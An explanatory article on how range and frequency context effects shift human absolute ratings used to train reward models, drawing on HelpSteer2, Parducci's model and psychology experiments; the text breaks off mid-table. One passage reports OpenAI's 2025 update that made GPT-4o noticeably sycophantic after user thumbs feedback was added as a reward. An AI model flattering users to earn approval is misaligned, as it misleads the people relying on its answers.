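# Range and frequency effects in the human ratings that train reward models

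## Absolute ratings and how they become rewards

Range and frequency effects are shifts in a person's ratings caused by the other items they have seen. Someone who scores answers from 0 to 4 bases each score partly on where the answer falls between the worst and best in the set, and partly on its rank. The same answer can therefore get a different score in a different set. These effects matter in artificial intelligence because developers use human ratings to build models that score chatbot answers, synthetic speech, images and robot behavior, and then use those scores in further training.

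Suppose a chatbot gives a sound, slightly wordy answer about treating eczema. Three raters see it in a set of mostly poor answers and give it a 4. Months later, three raters see the same answer in a set of mostly excellent ones and give it a 3. A developer who merges the two sets has two labels for one answer and must decide which the model should learn.

An *item* is whatever the rater judges, such as a response, a speech clip or a harmful text. A *rating scale* is a fixed series of scores, often with a written description of each level. An *absolute rating* is one item's score on such a scale, as opposed to a choice between items. A *batch* is a set of items that one group of raters scores in one collection round. The *context* of an item is the other items a rater has seen or has in mind when scoring it. A *reward model* learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then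 train another model to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Quality, leniency and context

Leaving aside noise, a score can differ because the items differ in quality, because one rater is more generous than another, or because the surrounding items differ. A rough way to write this down is

$$s_{ijb} = q_i + l_j + c_{ib} + \text{noise}$$

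where $s_{ijb}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ in batch $b$, $q_i$ is the item's quality (whatever the developer wants the scale to measure), $l_j$ is the rater's personal leniency, and $c_{ib}$ is the push the item gets from its context. The range-frequency model replaces that last term with something more exact, built from the item's position in the range and its rank.

A lenient rater gives high marks in every batch, while a context effect comes from the set of items and affects everyone who rates that set. The eczema answer had the same text in both batches, so quality can't explain the difference in its scores. If different people rated the two batches, leniency and context are both possible explanations, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them. If the same people rated both, fixed leniency is ruled out too, though their standards may have drifted over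 the months for some other reason. A clean test randomly assigns raters to different sets that contain the same item and has them all rate it in the same week.

Adding raters helps with leniency, because generous and strict raters partly cancel out in the average. It helps much less with context effects. If all three raters of an item saw similar sets of items, their scores shift in the same direction, and so does the average. Agreement statistics don't reveal this shift either, since three raters who all give an item a 4 in one batch and a 3 in another agree perfectly both times.

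### Fitting the score itself

HelpSteer2, an open dataset from NVIDIA, uses absolute labels for language-model answers. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The guidelines describe every level. For helpfulness, a 4 means that the response fully meets the spirit of the request, while a 3 means that it is mostly helpful but has "some room for improvement". How much room a rater sees plausibly depends on what better answers that rater has seen, so context may affect ratings even on a well-described scale.

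About 1,000 raters in the United States rated the responses through the contractor Scale AI. At least three raters scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it, and the team kept the three scores that agreed best. Filtering at various stages removed roughly half of all annotations and left 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final data. Because the pool was so large, individual raters seldom scored the same sets of items, which makes it hard to tell a strict rater from one who happened to get weak responses.

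The reward model is a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal representation at the end of the response into five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimizes the squared error. For a single attribute,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the response, $s_i$ the human score and $r$ the model's prediction. This is *regression*. Applied to the eczema answer, it gives a mechanical reply to the opening question. A model that sees the answer once with a 4 and once with a 3 does best by predicting 3.5, a score that neither group gave. If the answer turned up three times with a 4 and once with a 3, the best prediction would be 3.75, so the mix of batches decides the reward.

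The clash is usually hidden because each answer appears in only one batch, and the model fits the label it has. If the batches also differ in topic or style, the model can learn to associate a batch's shift in ratings with its topic or style.

### Fitting choices between items

The main alternative starts from choices. A rater sees two responses, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt $x$ and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between their rewards into a probability:

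$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Only the gap enters the formula, and this has a consequence that matters a good deal for context effects. Take any function of the prompt alone, $f(x)$, and define a new reward $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Then

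$$r'(x,a)-r'(x,b)=r(x,a)+f(x)-r(x,b)-f(x)=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

so $r'$ predicts exactly the same preferences as $r$. Two answers to a tax question could have rewards of 4 and 2, or of 104 and 102, and no within-prompt comparison would favor one version over the other. Wang and colleagues used this argument in the HelpSteer2 paper to defend regression: under Bradley-Terry, a response with reward 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with reward 2 on another, whereas under regression it is. The second half of that claim holds only if raters used the scale in the same way for both prompts. Regression needs a scale that the prompts share, and it takes that scale from the raters, context effects included.

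How much the free offset harms later training is less clear. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that a term depending only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged under the standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a reference model. The best policy stays the same because the model chooses among responses to one prompt, and all of them get the same bonus. *HelpSteer2* nevertheless treats the offsets as a practical difficulty, since the training loss does not account for them. The two positions are compatible. The offsets don't change the best policy, but they add noise to training steps that compare rewards from different prompts. Methods that first subtract each prompt's average reward avoid this noise.

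Developers can also turn absolute ratings into differences. Lee and colleagues analyzed a loss that fits $r(x,a)-r(x,b)$ to the difference between the two human scores, so any constant added to both scores cancels. They proved that this removes the error from disturbances that depend only on the prompt. For linear models, however, it can also make the estimates noisier, so neither this approach nor fitting the scores directly is always better. Subtraction also wouldn't correct a batch in which raters stretched their scores, because the differences would be stretched too.

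*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest comparison of regression and Bradley-Terry. It added pairwise choices for the same prompts and responses as HelpSteer2, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with a known better answer. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, plain Bradley-Terry scored 91.5, and a version of Bradley-Terry that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7. These scores are close, but the test doesn't address the question of scale, because it checks only whether the better of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher reward. The pairwise choices also show how coarse a five-level scale is, since raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

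### Who still collects absolute ratings

In 2025 and 2026, human raters who train reward models more often choose between items than rate them singly. NVIDIA also moved to comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected more than 40,000 of them from over 6,400 raters, on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response brings back some of the scale problem. Labels from one contractor's raters clustered near -2 and 2, while those from another's clustered near 0. The researchers attributed this to either the contractors' training of raters or easier prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a chat system in production, also describes Bradley-Terry reward models built on preference data. For images, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*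 (2026) calls pairwise human preferences the typical training data.

Some reward models still output absolute scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on visual generation, uses pairwise preferences to help train the reward model but has it score candidates one at a time, partly because 16 candidates then need only 16 evaluations, rather than the 120 needed to compare every pair. Some developers compare responses despite the extra computation. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses together, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and adds a comparative score from 1 to 6, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports comparing all pairs of outputs for each prompt. In robotics, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) found that its model's pairwise outputs tracked human judgments better than its single-item scores did, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.42. This result concerns the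 model's output format and doesn't show which kind of label people give more reliably.

AI models now do some of the rating. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, contains ratings from GPT-4 instead of humans. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the newer rubric approach, in which a language model typically scores a response on explicit criteria and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores.

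Human absolute ratings persist where a comparison would lose something the developer wants, or where they are easy to get:

- **Text.** Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 research ideas from -2 to 2, while three language models scored the same ideas on 0-to-100 scales. Each rater got a separate reward model, which learned both the numbers and the ranking within each request. Separate models keep one person's leniency out of another's labels. They do nothing about context.
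- **Speech.** Listeners rate clips, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). Lee and colleagues list speech quality among the fields where such numerical labels exist, and note that some developers now train on pairs built from them.
- **Video.** Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, replaced both comparisons and five-level scores with a pass or fail for each of 250,000 training videos. In a trial with five raters, single-video labels agreed better than comparisons did (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.49 against 0.35). They then paired passes with fails from different prompts. Across prompts the offset no longer cancels, so this design needs a pass mark that stays put from batch to batch, even though its loss is a form of Bradley-Terry.
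- **Robotics.** Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, learned rewards from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" for single stretches of behavior. Their case for ratings is that a comparison of two poor attempts cannot express that both are poor. They also expect raters' standards to shift, and their method merges the lowest categories as the robot improves.
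- **User feedback.** A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an absolute rating with two levels. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names such feedback among the signals that shape the company's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update added it as a further reward signal, and that the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, and that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Context played no part in that account, though nobody controls which earlier answers a user has in mind when pressing the button.

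### Uses that depend on the absolute value

A shift that moves all ratings equally is harmless if a developer only ranks responses to one prompt and raters saw those responses in the same context. It can cause errors in other uses, the most common of which is pooling batches. Regression on the pooled ratings treats every 3 as the same quality, whichever set of answers it came from.

The label also matters when a developer filters answers by score. A developer who keeps only answers that score 3.5 or more would keep the eczema answer under one label and discard it under the other. The sources disagree about which reward models can support such a threshold. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* recommends single-image scores for thresholding and filtering, even when they come from Bradley-Terry training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* allows an absolute threshold only for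 regression models, whose scores typically stay between 0 and 4; the rewards from its best Bradley-Terry model ran from -33.5 to about 2.7. The offset argument supports the stricter view, because within-prompt comparisons don't fix the zero point. A Bradley-Terry model may still have small offsets, but a developer would have to check that separately.

Combining attribute scores also requires comparable scales. For part of its training, HelpSteer2 combined predicted scores into a single "goodness" value, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Suppose a batch of unusually accurate answers makes raters stricter about correctness but doesn't change their coherence scores. A one-point drop in correctness then lowers an answer's goodness by 0.8 points, and a reward model that has learned the stricter labels applies that reduction in training.

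Absolute ratings are perhaps most vulnerable to context effects when a team uses them to track progress over time, because the context changes along with the answer quality the team wants to measure. If each new model version is rated in its own batch, and raters judge its answers mainly against one another, the average may stay near 3 while the answers get better.

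## Predicting a rating from the set of items around it

The range-frequency model gives an exact form to $c_{ib}$, the push an item gets from its context. The psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes each judgment as a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i, \qquad R_i=\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}, \qquad F_i=\frac{\text{rank}_i-1}{N-1}$$

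$s_i$ is the item's quality to the rater, apart from any context. The *range value* $R_i$ is where that quality falls between the lowest and highest in the context. The *frequency value* $F_i$ is the item's rank among the $N$ items, rescaled so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. The *range weight* $w$ is the share of the judgment based on the range value. A linear step then converts the judgment $J_i$ to a rating, which is $1+4J_i$ on a scale from 1 to 5.

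Each half of the formula describes a habit of raters. Under the range principle, raters divide the distance between the worst and best items into equal intervals, one for each score. If quality runs from 0 to 10 and the scale has five scores, each score covers two units of quality. Under the frequency principle, raters use every score about equally often. Given 50 answers and five scores, they assign each score to ten answers, even if 30 of the answers are almost equally good. The two principles predict the same ratings when the items are evenly spaced in quality, but different ratings when the items cluster.

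The frequency principle can look like a mistake, yet it can make ratings more informative, because a rater who gives nearly everything a 4 conveys little about which answers are better. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) note in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* that other researchers have derived the principle mathematically from the aim of transmitting as much information as possible.

The usual estimate of $w$ is about 0.5, so range and rank count roughly equally. Birnbaum and Rouvere take this figure from a summary of earlier studies. They use $w$ for the weight on the frequency value instead of the range value, which makes no difference at 0.5 but reverses the meaning of any other number. Most people fall between the two principles, and a few follow only one. The rating format also affects $w$, including the number of categories, which Parducci and Wedell studied.

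### One item in three batches

Suppose an item has a quality of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three groups of raters each see it in a different batch of seven items and score it from 1 to 5. All the raters weight range and rank equally, and nothing outside the batch influences their scores.

| Batch | Qualities of the items | Range value | Frequency value | Rating of the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
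| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 10 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 3.87 |
| B | 0, **6**, 7, 8, 9, 9.5, 10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 2.53 |
| C | 5, **6**, 7, 8, 9, 9.5, 10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.73 |

Batches A and B have the same worst and best items, so the item lies 60% of the way up the range in both. Its rank falls from second best in A to second worst in B, which alone lowers its rating by 1.33 points. Batches B and C differ only in their worst item, which has a quality of 0 in B and 5 in C. The item is still second worst in C, but it now lies near the bottom of the range, and its rating falls by another 0.80 points. Psychologists call such a shift in a rating away from the surrounding items *contrast*.

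If 0 and 10 are the worst and best answers possible, a quality of 6 corresponds to 3.4 on the five-point scale. The context then shifts the rating by +0.47 in batch A, -0.87 in batch B and -1.67 in batch C.

These numbers depend on the range weight $w$. The gap between A and B is $2.67(1-w)$, and the gap between B and C is $1.6w$. Raters who went only by range would give the item 3.4 in both A and B. Raters who went only by rank would give it 4.33 in A and 1.67 in both B and C.

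Because ratings depend partly on rank, a given difference in quality also changes the rating more where items are crowded together. In batch A, where most items are poor, the step from a quality of 3 to 4 adds 0.53 points. Between 6 and 10, where there are no other items, each unit of quality adds only 0.28 points. Adding a constant to all the scores in a batch can't correct this frequency effect, because it leaves the gaps between scores unchanged.

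Items that a rater remembers also count. *Context effects on tempo and pleasantness judgments for Beatles songs* (Rashotte and Wedell, 2012) defines the ends of the range as the lowest and highest values that come to mind at the time of judgment. Suppose a rater of batch C also remembers one terrible answer with a quality of 0, and this memory counts like any other item. The item's range value rises from 0.20 to 0.60, its frequency value rises from 0.17 to 0.29, and its rating rises by about one point, from 1.73 to 2.77.

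### How much of a difference between batches survives

The model also has a consequence for batch averages, and it follows from a simple fact about ranks. If there are no ties, the frequency values in any batch are $0, \frac{1}{N-1}, \frac{2}{N-1}, \dots, 1$, and their average is

$$\bar F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{k-1}{N-1}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\cdot\frac{N(N-1)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The average rank is the same in a batch of superb answers as in a batch of dreadful ones. All information about the overall level of a batch must therefore come through the range values:

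$$\bar J = w\bar R+\frac{1-w}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+w\,\frac{\bar s-\text{midpoint}}{\text{range}}$$

where the midpoint lies halfway between the worst and best items. Parducci gives the second form. If two batches have the same endpoints, a share $w$ of the true difference between their averages survives in the ratings and the rest disappears.

Batches A and B have average qualities of 3.71 and 7.07, which correspond to 2.49 and 3.83 on the five-point scale, a true difference of 1.34 points. Their average ratings are 2.74 and 3.41, a difference of 0.67. The measured improvement is therefore half the true one, although no rater made a careless error and the order of the items within each batch is correct.

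When the endpoints move as well, a better batch can even get a lower average rating. Batch C replaces batch B's one worthless answer with a mediocre one and is otherwise the same. On the five-point scale, its true average is 0.29 points higher, but its average rating is 0.30 points lower (3.11 against 3.41), because the other items no longer look as good without the worthless answer. Parducci makes the same point about the top of the range. In an example with cash prizes, he replaces half of the best prizes with larger ones, and the predicted average satisfaction falls from 4.5 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale.

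If every item in a batch improves by the same amount, all the range values and ranks stay the same, and so does every rating. This is the extreme case of an average rating that stays near 3 while successive model versions get better. In practice, raters remember earlier answers and have some idea of what a good one looks like, so part of the improvement should still show. How much shows depends on how strongly those memories affect ratings compared with the rest of the batch.

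### Tests with numerals, squares and exam scores

Psychologists have usually tested the model by giving people sets of items that are distributed differently across the range. Most items lie near the top in a negatively skewed set, such as batch B, with a few far below, and near the bottom in a positively skewed set, such as batch A. The model predicts that an item in the middle of the range will get a lower rating in the negatively skewed set, because more items outrank it, even though the average rating of the whole set will be higher.

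Parducci collected published comparisons from his own and others' laboratories and put them on a scale from 0 to 1, where a difference of 0.25 corresponds to one point on a five-point scale.

| What people rated | Item near the middle: lower in the negatively skewed set by | Average of all ratings: higher in the negatively skewed set by |
|---|---|---|
| Size of numerals (2 comparisons) | 0.21 and 0.42 | 0.19 and 0.11 |
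| Size of squares (4 comparisons) | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Number of dots | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sweetness of drinks | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Pleasantness of faces | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Satisfaction with money won | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Both predictions held in every comparison. On a five-point scale, the shift in the middle item would be 0.84 and 1.68 points for numerals, and between 0.64 and 1.04 points for squares. The shift for numerals is striking because nobody can misperceive the number 500 or be unsure how it compares with 400. Some of the experiments, including the one with money, also moved the endpoints, so not every row of the table isolates the effect of rank. The gap between batches A and B is 0.33 on the table's scale, larger than all but one of the shifts listed. Real batches with milder skew should show smaller gaps.

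These judgments have little in common with grading an essay or a chatbot's reply. An experiment in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983) is somewhat closer. In it, 160 undergraduates rated the academic performance of hypothetical students from 1 ("Very Very Bad performance") to 9 ("Very Very Good performance"), in most conditions using two exam scores. The hypothetical students were grouped into two classes, with 40 students appearing in both. Each class also had 120 other students, mostly weak ones in one class and mostly strong ones in the other.

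The shared students got higher ratings in the weak class. After the researchers rescaled the average ratings so that the lowest and highest shared students stood at 0 and 1, the remaining 38 students all lay above the straight line between those endpoints in the weak class and below it in the strong class. The range-frequency model fitted these averages almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.998. Showing participants in some conditions a chart of the whole class's scores on the first exam made almost no difference, so the shift doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the distribution.

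In the same experiment, a poor result on one exam mattered less in the weak class if the other result was good, but more in the strong class. An analyst who saw only the weak class might have concluded that people treat the exams as substitutes, while one who saw only the strong class might have concluded that people demand success on both. Mellers and Birnbaum showed that adding the two exam results and then applying the range-frequency effect to the total explained both patterns. Anyone who combines several attributes of language-model answers into one score could make a similar mistake. If accuracy seems to matter more in well-written answers than in clumsy ones, the cause may be the mix of answers in the batch.

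### Adaptation-level theory

Adaptation-level theory, an older account of context effects that Harry Helson developed from the 1940s, needs much less information about the set. It holds that everything a person has experienced on some dimension pools into one weighted average, the *adaptation level*. People call an item average if it lies at that level and judge other items by their distance from it. Birnbaum and Rouvere illustrate this with a 1963 study that asked at what age an adult is neither young nor old. The answer rose with the age of the group, from 36 among children of about 10 to 41 among college students and 49 among people in their seventies.

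Adaptation-level theory also predicts contrast, because an item of quality 6 is above the average quality in batch A (3.71) and below it in batch B (7.07). But since only the average matters in that theory, every item's rating should drop by the same amount from A to B, including the best item's. In the range-frequency model, the worst and best items get a 1 and a 5 in both batches, and only the ratings in between can shift.

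Parducci's experiment with money tests another difference between the adaptation-level and range-frequency models. Participants turned over cards to win money and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per card, mostly near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average. Distances from an average cancel out, so a pure adaptation-level model predicts that both groups will be equally satisfied on average. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second's 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that the range-frequency model predicts with $w=0.5$. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average as high as 4.5.

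The money experiment changed both the endpoints and the ranks. Cunha and Shulman (2011) ran a cleaner test in *Assimilation and Contrast in Price Evaluations*. They had students rate how expensive 13 cheeses were on a scale from 0 to 100. The cheapest always cost $3.95 and the most expensive $43.55. Two target cheeses, at $20.45 and $23.75, appeared in every set. In the control set, the targets ranked sixth and seventh from the bottom and the average price was $23.75. In a second set, the average was the same but the targets ranked ninth and tenth. In a third, the targets again ranked sixth and seventh but the average was $18.98.

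Among students who had just practiced telling two brands of cheese apart, changing the targets' ranks raised their average rating from 48.5 to 57.9. Adaptation-level theory cannot explain this, because the average price had not changed. With equal weights, the range-frequency model predicts a rise of 12.5 points, somewhat more than the actual 9.5. Lowering the average price raised the ratings by 3.9 points, in the direction adaptation-level theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment clearly shows that rank matters when the mean is fixed, but it is weaker evidence that the mean has no influence. Students who had practiced a different task responded quite differently, in a way that neither theory predicts.

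### Actual ranks or an inferred distribution

People who rate hundreds of answers don't keep an exact count of how many were worse than the current one. They may instead rely on a rough impression of the batch. A recent dispute about satisfaction with pay centered on this possibility.

In *Which social comparisons influence happiness with unequal pay*, Putnam-Farr and Morewedge (2021) argued that people compare their pay with the average and with the nearer extreme, which is the highest salary for those paid above the average and the lowest for those paid below it. In their experiments, these comparisons affected happiness more than rank did. They explained this by people's known ability to pick up summary statistics, such as the mean and the extremes, from a group of values at a glance.

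In reply, Wort, Walasek and Brown (2022), in *Rank-Based Alternatives to Mean-Based Ensemble Models of Satisfaction With Earnings*, proposed that people use such information to infer a whole distribution and then judge an amount by its rank within it. Birnbaum and Rouvere give a mathematical version of this inferred-distribution theory, in which people assume a bell curve:

$$\hat F(s)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

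Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. People estimate the center $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ from the mean and endpoints of the items they have seen. Rank still matters in this account, but it is an item's rank in an imagined set, which has the same shape regardless of the real set's shape.

Comparing batches A and B can't show whether ratings depend on actual or inferred ranks, because the batches have different means and both versions predict a shift. To separate the two versions, Birnbaum and Rouvere built two lists of 22 salaries with the same endpoints ($40,000 and $52,000) and nearly the same mean ($45,700 and $46,400), but clustered the salaries in different places. Each participant saw one list, imagined that these were the salaries of equally qualified colleagues, and rated from 1 to 7 how happy each salary would make them.

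| Salary | Rank from the bottom, first list | Rank from the bottom, second list | Which list gave it the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | 7 | 2 | First |
| $44,000 | 8 | 8 | About equal |
| $46,000 | 9 | 14 | Second |
| $48,000 | 15 | 15 | About equal |
| $50,000 | 21 | 16 | First |

The advantage switched from one list to the other and back, exactly where the actual ranks did. No theory that uses only the mean and the spread, or the mean and the endpoints, can predict two such switches. This counts against adaptation-level theory, Putnam-Farr and Morewedge's account, and the bell-curve version of inferred-distribution theory.

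A second experiment tested whether rank alone could explain the ratings. Thirteen salaries between $42,000 and $50,000 kept the same ranks in four lists, while the lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest either $52,000 or $70,000. The ratings rose most steeply with salary in the list with the narrowest range and least steeply in the list with the widest, although a theory based purely on rank predicts no change. The average ratings from one list, plotted against those from another, lay close to a straight line, so changing the endpoints mostly shifted and stretched the ratings. Changing the ranks in the first experiment had changed them nonlinearly.

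The support for the range-frequency model is strong but has limits. Birnbaum and Rouvere left 104 of the 325 participants in the first experiment out of the main analysis because they gave every salary the same rating or answered in another unusual pattern. Some of these people commented that nobody could live on such salaries, or that they would be unhappy anywhere that paid equal colleagues unequally. Judging pay raises questions of fairness, unlike judging the size of a square. In the second experiment, the shifts in the remaining data were smaller than the simple model predicts. *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects* describes a later study in which each person judged salaries in several contexts. The usual effects appeared, except that people were less satisfied with the lowest salary when the top one was higher. The model predicts no such difference, because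 the lowest salary in a set always has a range value and a frequency value of 0.

How the items are presented may matter more than any of this for ratings of chatbot answers. The participants had the whole list of salaries in front of them before they started, so they could easily see the actual ranks. Raters of model outputs usually see them one or a few at a time, and never the whole batch, so they may have to rely on a distribution they infer.

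Outside experience also shapes that impression. *Do student evaluations of university reflect inaccurate beliefs or actual experience?* found that students' beliefs about what happened at other universities varied widely, and that their satisfaction depended on where they believed their own experience ranked. Similarly, Birnbaum and Rouvere found that among full-time workers, those who earned more gave the same salaries lower ratings. Fitting the range-frequency model to these ratings suggested that people earning under $40,000 had a range of about $27,000 to $58,000 in mind, and people earning $85,000 or more a range of about $39,000 to $69,000. A rater who uses an excellent chatbot every day probably brings a higher range to the task than one who has never used a chatbot, so the two will disagree even about identical batches.

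### Perception or response

When a rater scores the eczema answer lower among excellent answers, the answer may seem worse to them, or it may seem just as good as before but they now reserve the number 4 for something better. Psychologists who study judgment have long disputed which of these happens, and single ratings can't settle the question because both possibilities produce the same scores.

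A year before their experiment with exam scores, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) found a way to separate the two in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*. They asked people to rate the darkness of dot patterns. Six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, appeared in two sets, one with five additional light patterns and the other with five additional dark ones. The ratings of single patterns shifted as the range-frequency model predicts, on both a 5-point and a 100-point scale. The ratings of 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those of 60 and 90 dots in the set with more light patterns, and closer together in the set with more dark patterns.

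If the added patterns had changed how dark the dots looked, people who compared patterns directly should have shown the same reversal. Another 80 people judged the difference or the ratio in darkness between pairs from the same two sets. The order of their judgments was largely the same in both sets. Mellers and Birnbaum used these comparisons to estimate how dark each pattern seemed, and the estimates from the two sets were nearly identical. They concluded that the context had changed how people turned their impressions into numbers, but not the impressions themselves. They reached the same conclusion in later work on exam scores.

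This result favors collecting choices, since a distortion that affected single ratings did not appear in direct comparisons. But when the same researchers had 157 people compare the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, the surrounding patterns did change how dark a pattern seemed. People apparently compare two different kinds of thing by first judging each against its own kind. Choosing the clearer of two explanations resembles comparing dots with dots, but choosing between an accurate answer and a friendly one may be more like comparing dots with circles, so context could affect that choice too.

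Some evidence suggests that context can affect more than the response. In Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often blue items appeared shifted the boundary of what people called blue. In a task that used no color names, how similar people judged colors to be depended on whether the set contained equal numbers from two categories or 90% from one. Memory may be affected too. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* examines how crowding within a set of values biases people's later recall of those values, which is hard to attribute to the use of a rating scale.

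Rashotte and Wedell, however, played Beatles songs at altered speeds to test whether a shift in people's tempo ratings also shifts the tempo they prefer. If hearing slow versions made a normal tempo actually sound faster, the people whose ratings shifted most should also have shifted most in their preferred tempo. The two shifts were unrelated on most measures.

The experiments with dots and exam scores are the most direct evidence, and they indicate that the ordinary range-frequency effect mainly changes how people report their impressions, rather than the impressions themselves. Context may still alter impressions in some tasks, and these studies don't establish whether rating language-model answers is one of them. Either way, a developer who trains on absolute ratings gets shifted labels, because the reward model is trained only on the number. If raters have only changed how they use the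 scale, a suitable conversion can recover their impressions, and direct comparisons can avoid the problem. But if context makes the answers seem better or worse, comparisons may shift too, and converting the numbers can't recover a judgment unaffected by context because the rater never made one.

Scores from groups with different contexts may put items in the wrong order. When Mellers and Birnbaum asked people to estimate darkness as a ratio to a standard, one group's average for 27 dots was higher than another group's average for 40 dots, although every group judged 40 dots to be darker than 27. Birnbaum and Rouvere recall a plainer case, in which one group rated how big the number 9 is, another rated 221, and 9 was rated bigger. Presumably people judged 9 against other small numbers and 221 against numbers in the hundreds.

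### When ratings move towards the context

Sometimes a rating shifts towards the surrounding items instead of away from them. This is called *assimilation*, and in a pooled dataset it would make a mediocre answer look better when rated among excellent ones. Both the item rated just before and the whole set can cause it.

In the cheese experiment, whether students showed contrast depended on what they had practiced beforehand. Those who showed it had learned to predict a cheese's brand from its features. The others had learned to predict a missing feature from the brand and the remaining features, which directs attention to what a typical member of the group is like. For these students, lowering the average price lowered the targets' ratings from 52.8 to 44.7, and changing the targets' ranks had no detectable effect. Adaptation-level theory cannot explain this result, because it predicts that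 a lower average makes the targets seem more expensive.

Cunha and Shulman got a similar result with portable media players and two versions of an advertisement. One version asked whether the reader could tell a high-performance player apart from the others. Participants who saw it rated the target prices lower when the highest price in the set was higher (53.4 instead of 59.3), a contrast effect. The other version asked what features the reader expected from a high-performance player. Participants who saw that version rated the target prices higher when the average price was higher (59.3 instead of 54.5), and raising the highest price made no significant difference.

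The researchers interpret both experiments in terms of goals. People show contrast when they want to tell items apart and assimilation when they want to know what the items have in common. Scoring answers for quality mostly means telling them apart, so contrast is the better default expectation. Guidelines that dwell on what a typical good answer looks like could weaken or even reverse the contrast, though experiments on prices can't show how often that happens with written answers.

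Assimilation also occurs when the most pleasant value lies between two extremes, as with the tempo of a song. In Rashotte and Wedell's experiments, listeners who had heard mostly fast versions of a song rated a given tempo as slower than other listeners did (contrast), but their favorite tempo moved towards the fast versions (assimilation). Familiarity with the song did not prevent either effect. The contrast in tempo ratings carried over to a similar song but the shift in favorite tempo did not, which suggests that the two effects have separate causes.

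Length is a parallel case in language-model answers. Raters who see a batch of long answers might score a medium one as less verbose than usual and also come to prefer longer answers. The verbosity label would then move away from the batch and the helpfulness label towards it, so applying the same correction to both would make one of them worse.

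## Measuring how far ratings of machine outputs shift

The most direct measurements of context effects in ratings of machine outputs come from research on synthetic speech, which relies heavily on mean opinion scores. Researchers call one such effect *range-equalizing bias*, listeners' tendency to spread their scores over the whole scale however narrow the range of quality. The range-frequency model predicts a similar shift when the worst or best item changes, as it does between batches B and C.

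### Removing the weaker speech systems

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), Cooper and Yamagishi had new listeners rate only the better systems from a set that earlier listeners had rated together. The set contained 187 speech systems from more than a decade of work, counting some recordings of real people as systems. The original scores came from their 2021 paper *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, in which 304 native Japanese speakers each heard one clip from every system.

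For the new tests, Cooper and Yamagishi sorted the systems by their original scores and kept roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%. They recruited 200 native speakers of English, each limited to one test. Each listener rated 176 to 186 clips from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good") and never heard the removed systems.

| Test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from a system's original score | Significant differences among the top 11 systems | Rank correlation with the original scores (top 11) |
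|---|---|---|---|---|---|
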